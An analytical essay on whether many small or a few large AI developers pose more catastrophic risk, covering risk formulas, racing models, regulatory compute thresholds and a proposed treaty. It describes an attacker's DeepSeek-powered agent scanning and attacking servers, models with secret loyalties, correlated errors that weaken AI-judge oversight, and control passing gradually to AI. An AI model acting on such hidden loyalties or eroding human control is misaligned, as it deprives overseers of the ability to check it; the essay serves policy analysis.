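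Amodei replied on November 25, the day the article appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. "Turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea," he wrote, and he compared the idea to the old claim that autocrats decide faster than democracies. He said society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He is more open to AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug, though he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors.

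He also accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talk about human control while selling much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei's post is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wants AI to govern, and the evidence about his employees comes from anonymous sources. Everyone in the dispute also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and its rivals gain if the public distrusts it.

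OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that OpenAI thinks people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This differs from relying on alignment alone, although Amodei has also called for limits on the pace of development. thezvi doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan, and thinks the only good alternative is not to build superintelligence.

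Ball argues that control could pass to AI without anyone choosing to hand it over. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his personal views, he imagines a company whose AI does nearly everything better without people. Its managers give up control because their involvement only slows the business down, and competitors have to follow. Thousands of firms, many of them small, could do the same, and models from a few large developers might then make most of their decisions.

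## Would fewer and larger developers be safer than many small ones?

People who fear small groups often want a few large, well-supervised projects to do all advanced AI development, while those who fear large firms and states want power spread more widely. Both views depend on how risk adds up across projects.

If N independent projects each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

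1 − (1 − p)^N

| Projects | Chance for each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

Five large projects can therefore be as dangerous as a thousand small ones. Merging the five into one would make the world safer only if the merged project's risk was below 9.6%. The merged project would have no close rival and could do more safety work, but it would also have five times the chips and probably a more capable model.

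The formula treats p as known. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no small group can reach the dangerous level at all, and a 10% chance that each has a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per group is still 0.01%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among a thousand groups falls from 9.5% to 6.3%. With ten thousand groups, it falls from 63% to 10%. If the main uncertainty is whether small groups can reach that level at all, the number of groups matters much less.

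### When projects copy the same model

Small groups often start from a downloaded model, so their accidents may have a common cause. Suppose a thousand groups run copies of ten models, with a hundred groups per model, and each model has a 0.01% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all its copies fail together. The chance of at least one failure is now 0.1%. But the average number of failing projects is the same as before, because each failure now involves a hundred projects.

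When many developers copy one model instead of building their own, their systems share its flaws and are more likely to fail together. This makes the world safer if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, because there are fewer independent chances of one, but more dangerous if defenders could contain one runaway system and not a hundred. Copying does less to prevent misuse than accidents, since the groups that download a model still have different intentions.

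Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar result in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

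Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, and two models get every easy question right and half the hard ones. Each scores 75%, so the usual formula for independent models predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 62.5% of questions. The actual figure will be 75%, even if neither model has influenced the other.

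In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to correct for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They also measured how differently the two models write by testing how much better a program compresses their texts together than separately. The pairs that wrote most differently still had excess agreement on wrong answers, but about half as much as the most similar pairs.

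When models from different companies make the same mistakes, they are less able to check each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. Exam mistakes like these are not accidents, but because models share them, five developers provide fewer than five independent checks.

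### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers also means that more people could make an honest mistake that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who could each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to take the step only if it would benefit everyone, but may misjudge the benefit. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but any agent who overestimates the benefit enough will still take it.

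In their model the step has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. When V is negative, an agent wrongly thinks it positive with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. The chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

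| True value of the step | 1 agent | 4 agents | 20 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (mildly harmful) | 16% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| −3 (clearly harmful) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 74% |

Having four developers instead of a thousand would prevent nearly all clearly harmful steps, but the four would still take a mildly harmful step half the time.

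A single developer can publish a model's weights, and nobody can undo it. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. But Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's precautions could not limit access to that model.

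The curse also applies when any one agent can spoil a joint effort. Suppose a pause in AI development works only if every developer joins, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. With five developers the pause fails 23% of the time, and with twenty it fails 64% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should offset the bias by becoming less willing to act alone. Agents can share their evidence, hold a vote or follow existing laws. An agent who can't consult the others can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of their examples, the only agent facing a choice should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that agents who know they are fallible avoid the curse by acting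 more cautiously. But agents need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a small developer may have no idea.

In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The suspension lasted until the next year, when participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines. Thousands of AI groups, some of them anonymous, would find it much harder to reach a similar agreement.

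The main objection is that mavericks, acting against the wishes of most people around them, started much of what people now consider progress, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards acting alone helped. The historical record is also a poor guide when one catastrophic mistake could outweigh many successes.

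### If anyone could cause mass destruction

The discussion so far has covered only people who mean well. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the three people who described the curse, considers those who don't mean well in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

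A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. If it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, a single person could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis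 is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger can come from small or large actors, depending on the technology. In a "Type-1" vulnerability, small groups can easily cause mass destruction. The more damage they can do, the less easy it has to be. If five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, civilisation might survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years. In a "Type-2a" vulnerability, only powerful actors can cause the destruction, but they have strong reasons to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if either side could have destroyed all the other's missiles by striking first.

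Bostrom thinks Type-1 vulnerabilities may require constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, which might cost $140 a year per person, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Surveillance of citizens wouldn't restrain governments in a Type-2a case, so that case would need strong global institutions. He also warns that if the wrong people took over a world government, nobody could challenge it.

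Somewhat reducing the number of small groups would do little against a Type-1 danger. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands. By the same reasoning, a government would have to cut the number of groups that have the technology by much more than half to make a large difference.

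Asya Bergal applies the hypothesis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. In Bergal (2020), *AGI in a vulnerable world*, the worry is that very many people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She lists conditions that would make this more likely:

- Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends more on software than on compute.
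- Individuals' compute grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a simpler extension of existing methods than safe AGI is.
- Organisations can't keep their software secret for long.

The condition about software doesn't seem to hold at the frontier, where compute has explained most of the differences between models. Secrecy matters less than she expected, because companies now publish the weights of models only months behind the best ones. She adds that even if somebody builds safe AGI first, it may not be able to protect people against unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards.

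In the discussion of Bergal's post, one reader thought the scenario unlikely, because a few developers would be able to build AGI before many could, and one of them probably would. Another replied that each developer might have only a 1% chance of building an unsafe AGI. In that case, the chance that at least one does is 5% with five capable developers and 63% with a hundred. The two readers disagree about how likely each developer is to build an unsafe AGI, and the number of developers matters most if that chance is low but not zero.

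### When rivals take risks to win

The many-projects formula assumes that each project's risk stays the same when others join. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops this assumption. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

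Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1 ÷ n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

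(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's choice matters, and it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

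| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by giving up all safety as by having the greatest possible capability, so teams are strongly tempted to skimp on safety. When μ is 6, capability matters far more and the risk is lower.

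Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. If capabilities are public, more teams probably put the runner-up closer to the leader, so the leader has to take more risk.

Knowing rivals' capabilities also tends to increase the danger, and teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But at μ = 1 in the table, the race is slightly safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

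Today's AI companies learn a lot about each other from benchmarks, so the bottom row is probably closest to their situation. Keeping results secret might make them race less, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check the companies' safety, an effect the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of trust, and trust would reduce enmity.

They conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers. But their model draws every team's capability from the same range, which doesn't describe a thousand groups with 300 chips each and three companies with over a million each. In the version where teams know each other's capabilities, a group far behind the leaders has no effect on the race. A merger between two leading companies could therefore make the leader more careful, while closing every small group would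 change nothing unless one of them was about to catch up.

### The cost of having one project

Merging all the leading developers would end the race between them, but it would also remove the rivals who could expose or oppose a dangerous project. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It considers merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader, and expects that either would need heavy involvement from the US government.

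A single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could also slow separate companies. A merger would also lose the benefits of competition. Competing companies have reasons to examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

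Merging American AI projects into one could increase or reduce the United States' lead over China. Combining all the chips might widen the lead, which would give the United States more time to pause at a dangerous point. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a big government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians might also find it hard to pause, even with a large lead, if supporters had justified the project as the way to beat China.

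The effect on theft is also uncertain. Suppose each of five projects independently has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41%, so a single project would be safer unless its risk was more than four times that of each smaller project. It could have government-level security, but it would be a more valuable target, and thieves might try harder and sooner. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

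Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to uncover wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty in its models. It could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a rival, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also work more closely with the president, so the two would be less able to check each other.

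Designers could try to prevent this, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But competing companies sell their models because they need the money. A single project would do so only because its rules required it, and it could ignore those rules once it had enough power. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good for this reason, though it calls the overall effect very uncertain.

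With the earlier numbers, merging five projects that each have a 2% accident risk can remove at most 9.6 percentage points of risk. If the merger also raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by more than that, and a dictatorship would be as bad as the accident, the merger isn't worth it. Nobody has good estimates of either the accident risk or the dictatorship risk. People who think AI is likely to escape human control will tend to favour fewer projects, while people who think developers can control it will worry more about who those developers are.

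Forethought also asks only about the leading developers. Merging them wouldn't reduce the number of small groups, and the leaders could still race even if the small groups closed.

### How small and large developers depend on each other

Another objection is that neither kind of developer is dangerous alone. Large developers decide what small groups can do by choosing which weights to publish and how well to protect the rest. Small groups supply ideas that large developers use at a much bigger scale. For example, FlashAttention, one of the improvements on Barnett's list, came from a small university team, and the largest developers adopted it.

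DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a few hundred employees, built its models on Google's Transformer design. It trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips in two months and has since released the weights of newer models.

An attacker using the names "knaithe" and "KnYuan" connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free tool that lets a language model run programs and carry out long tasks. The attacker sent instructions by Telegram, and the agent searched the internet for vulnerable computers, downloaded attack code that others had published, and tried it. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes the attacks, based on an investigation by Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team.

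The agent found 84 servers running a program called Langflow. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because of how its owner had set it up. The agent then chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks and runs on more than 647,000 servers reachable over the internet. It worked out which old version had two flaws that were fixed in newer ones. Unit 42 estimated that in minutes the agent did hundreds of hours of work choosing targets, but none of its attacks succeeded. The attacker also tried to break into more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded with three. Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent had misconfigured a file server, which exposed everything on it.

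The case partly supports the objection. One person could not have trained the DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek did not choose the targets. The attacker also needed the agent tool and the published attack code. But removing DeepSeek would probably not have prevented the attempt, because the attacker was also using models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The harm was also small and came from the part of the operation that a person did by hand. The case is therefore better evidence of how developers depend on each other than of how a catastrophe would happen.

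States can also depend on small groups. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a startup of about ten people that sold hacking tools for $44,500 to $74,000 to at least four groups of hackers. One buyer's activity overlapped with that of a group the US Justice Department says is backed by the Chinese government. The startup also used ChatGPT to help build a tool that decrypts stolen messages. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says hackers in China prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and has weak safeguards. The firm had not recorded any attacks that used the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for them to run. A model that is cheap to run may therefore do more harm for a while than a more powerful one.

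Whether large or small developers are more dangerous can also change over time. Large developers are the main danger when a capability first appears, but small groups may become the main danger once thousands of them can download it. If defenders then fix the weaknesses the capability exploits, the danger from small groups falls, but large developers may already have a new capability.

If developers depend on each other this much, a rule for large ones can also reduce the risk from small ones. When a large developer withholds a model's weights, removes dangerous knowledge before publishing them, or prevents their theft, it affects everyone who would have used the model. Ideas also move from small developers to large ones. A government could hardly review every university paper, but it could require a large company to test a model again after adopting a new method.

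This approach can't recall weights that are already public, and it doesn't cover a narrow biological model that a small group trains itself, or a cheap new method that works without a large developer's chips. Those dangers call for measures that work whoever the attacker is, such as fixing software vulnerabilities quickly and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Strict rules for large developers could also drive some of them out of business or into mergers, which would leave the rest with fewer rivals watching them.

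## Where do laws draw the line between small and large developers?

Laws on frontier AI draw the line first by the compute that went into a model, not by the developer's staff or chips. Most then also use the developer's revenue, so that the expensive duties fall only on companies that can pay for them.

| Law or proposal | Training compute above | Who has the heaviest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
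| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Any developer above the line | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Enacted |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Starts in 2027, many duties in 2028 |
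| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Pending |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | Those with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Proposal |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million at mid-range prices and would take decades on 300 chips. The "small" developers in the American laws are therefore startups that can spend that much on one run. A group with a few hundred chips has no duties under these laws.

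### State and European law

In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those that earn more than $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million while debating the bill, and dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits.

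Illinois kept an audit requirement in the law its governor signed in July 2026. According to National Law Review, large developers will need an audit every year from 2028 and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states these civil penalties apply to large developers, so a startup that ignored its reporting duties might not face a fine.

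*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. That is a good reason to start with the companies that know most about frontier models. But starting with them also means the law will produce almost no evidence about small groups, whose precautions nobody has measured.

The EU AI Act draws the line by a model's training compute, abilities and reach, not by its developer's revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold because of its abilities or reach, and the Act presumes that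 reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold as methods improve.

### Federal bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill in July 2026. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would begin when it starts training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels:

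- Every developer above the compute line would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- One with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have a government-licensed organisation assess its safety continuously.

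According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, about five companies would be in the top group. It says an earlier draft used revenue alone, so a lab with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. It calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence fits the description.

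The FRONTIER Act only partly closes the loophole for labs without revenue. Such a lab would have to report on its models, but it could spend $5 billion and never need an audit, because the Act's higher levels require both revenue and spending.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model in an emergency, including one used only internally. However, only the organisations that assess the top five or so companies would have to warn the Secretary of an imminent catastrophe. For other developers, the government would rely mainly on what they reported about themselves.

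Officials could raise the bill's compute and dollar thresholds but not lower them, even though they would have to consider improvements in algorithms. Such improvements are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers build the same model with less compute. The Canary Institute wants officials to have the power to lower the compute threshold.

In November Trahan released an updated version that would set a national minimum standard and add a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers.

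Other bills apply regardless of the developer's size. A 2025 Senate bill would require federal testing of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, whoever builds it, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

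### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this, and a spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that well-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A year earlier he had accused Anthropic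 of using regulation to hold back competitors.

Fixed compliance costs are a bigger burden for small firms. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would add 20% to the roughly $25 million cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, but would equal only 0.05% of Anthropic's 2025 spending.

But a law doesn't have to rely on compute alone. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that Anthropic's framework covers only developers that also have a high AI revenue or research budget. If the bill keeps that condition, most startups are exempt however much compute they use. Mirendil could still be covered if it trained a large enough model and spent most of its $1.2 billion in one year. Sacks may also be right about "eventually", because more companies will pass $500 million as the industry grows.

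The argument for the lower threshold is that 10²⁶ FLOP already misses important models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Sacks's comparison uses the largest training runs, so it overlooks models like GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Grok 4 and would fall below even the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

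When defending SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued more broadly that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Neither Clark nor David Sacks, the advisor in that headline, is neutral, because Anthropic gains from rules it can easily afford and Sacks's industry gains from having none.

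People who want stronger regulation also attacked the draft, in their case because it would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale that California's law defines. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that this threshold may need another look (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). thezvi objects that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

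### Four invented developers

Each kind of test rests on an assumption about size and risk, which is easiest to see with examples.

- A startup earns $5 million a year, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that can carry out complete cyberattacks.
- A distiller has trained a model on a frontier model's answers with 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $2.5 million. It attacks networks as well as the original.
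- A biology lab with 12 staff has trained a specialised model that can design toxins, with 10²² FLOP.
- A giant earns $200 billion a year, spends $5 billion a year on AI research and has a modest chatbot trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Test | Startup | Distiller | Biology lab | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Basic duties, unless designated | Exempt | Basic duties, unless designated |
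| California and Illinois | Reports only | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports only | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Dangerous abilities alone | Covered | Covered | Covered if the tests include biology | Exempt |
| $1 billion in research spending alone | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

A compute test assumes that dangerous abilities require a large training run. That is reasonable for the startup but wrong for the distiller, because the test leaves out the compute used to train the original model. European law does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating that data takes far less compute than training the model that produces it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed distillation directly by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute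 cost of more than $5 million, but it would not have covered a distiller who spent $2.5 million.

Fine-tuning gets stricter treatment than distillation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's total compute includes the original training run and any later modification. A group that spent $1,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP could arguably have a frontier model of its own, though a court might decide the group hadn't "trained" one.

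These laws would not cover the biology lab even if it used a hundred thousand times as much compute. California's law and the FRONTIER Act cover only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, and the EU's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been above that threshold and AlphaFold far below it.

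Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are, as the startup example shows. It does indicate whether the developer can afford to comply with the rules and roughly how many people a fault in its products would reach, so a revenue test is a good way to distribute the costs of compliance.

Testing models for dangerous abilities avoids all these proxies, and it is the only criterion in the table that covers both the distiller and the biology lab. But a developer can't run the tests until it has built the model, and a model that fails at a task today may succeed next month with better tools. Every small group would also have to test its models or have someone else do it, and exemptions are meant to spare small groups that burden.

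### Regulating models or companies

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended thresholds the same year because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, the calculation is simple, and a cloud company can check it. They propose using compute only to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide which precautions a model needs.

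The work of Mertens and colleagues supports both sides, since compute mattered far more at the frontier than below it. A threshold can therefore identify the leading models reasonably well, but it is poor evidence that the rest are harmless. Heim and Koessler's filter also works only if somebody keeps adjusting it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require 10²⁵ in about two years.

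Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2025 that governments regulate each of the largest AI companies as a whole, much as they supervise banks. Many of the dangers, such as poor security, careless internal use and a secret loyalty that passes from one model to the next, depend on how a company works rather than on any one model. A test based on research spending would also still cover a company that found a way to train its models with less compute. A model statute that Ball drafted applies transparency rules "only to the largest AI developers".

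Someone can support this approach without supporting every bill that uses it. Ramakrishnan called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad", according to thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

A test based on company size covers a large company whose chatbot is harmless but whose next model may not be. It misses small biology labs and small developers that distill larger models, so it relies on the assumption that small groups pose little risk. It also gives companies a reason to move risky work to firms the test doesn't cover. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of companies under common control, so a developer couldn't avoid the test by splitting itself into subsidiaries. But a minority investment doesn't amount to control, so Google's stake in Mirendil, for example, wouldn't by itself make the two count as one developer.

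### What training thresholds miss

None of these compute thresholds counts inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes only 10²⁴ if the finished model runs longer on each problem.

A threshold that counts only training compute would not require developers to report compute used for other purposes, even when the amount is large. For example, if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used 8,000 H100s for 88 hours, the chips could have performed up to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as Marin's entire training run.

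Defenders of thresholds can reply that only large companies and well-funded customers can afford inference on this scale. Those companies would often be above a training threshold anyway, and a cloud company can see who rents 8,000 chips. Ansari discusses a proposal to make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. This would be harder for inference than for training, because a provider would have to monitor millions of short requests instead of a few long jobs, and would intrude more on what people do.

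Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that the technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running its own model, and fine-tuning could remove the controls inside a model. A small group that runs a downloaded model on its own chips also avoids most checks by cloud companies.

### A treaty that would bind small groups

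Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI would not exempt small groups at all. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

| Activity | Rule under the treaty | Example |
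|---|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free | Vergnes's run |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | A 10²³ FLOP run on 300 chips |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Marin's run, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in a monitored facility | A group with 300 chips |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic utilisation, a group that kept them at home would need three to seven weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, so it could secretly exceed the limit for training without approval. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where the outright ban begins, would take 6 to 13 years. The chip limit therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the approval rule.

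Chip limits would not stop people from inventing better methods, since about half of the innovations Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s. A discovery like the one Byrnes expects would make the chip limits useless. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. Governments would enforce these restrictions partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

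People could keep using existing models under the treaty, which makes it less burdensome but leaves some use unmonitored. Ergo needs only 14 H100s to run, so a group could run it on an unmonitored machine. If an open-weight model that fits on 16 chips is already dangerous, a limit on training would come too late to prevent that danger.

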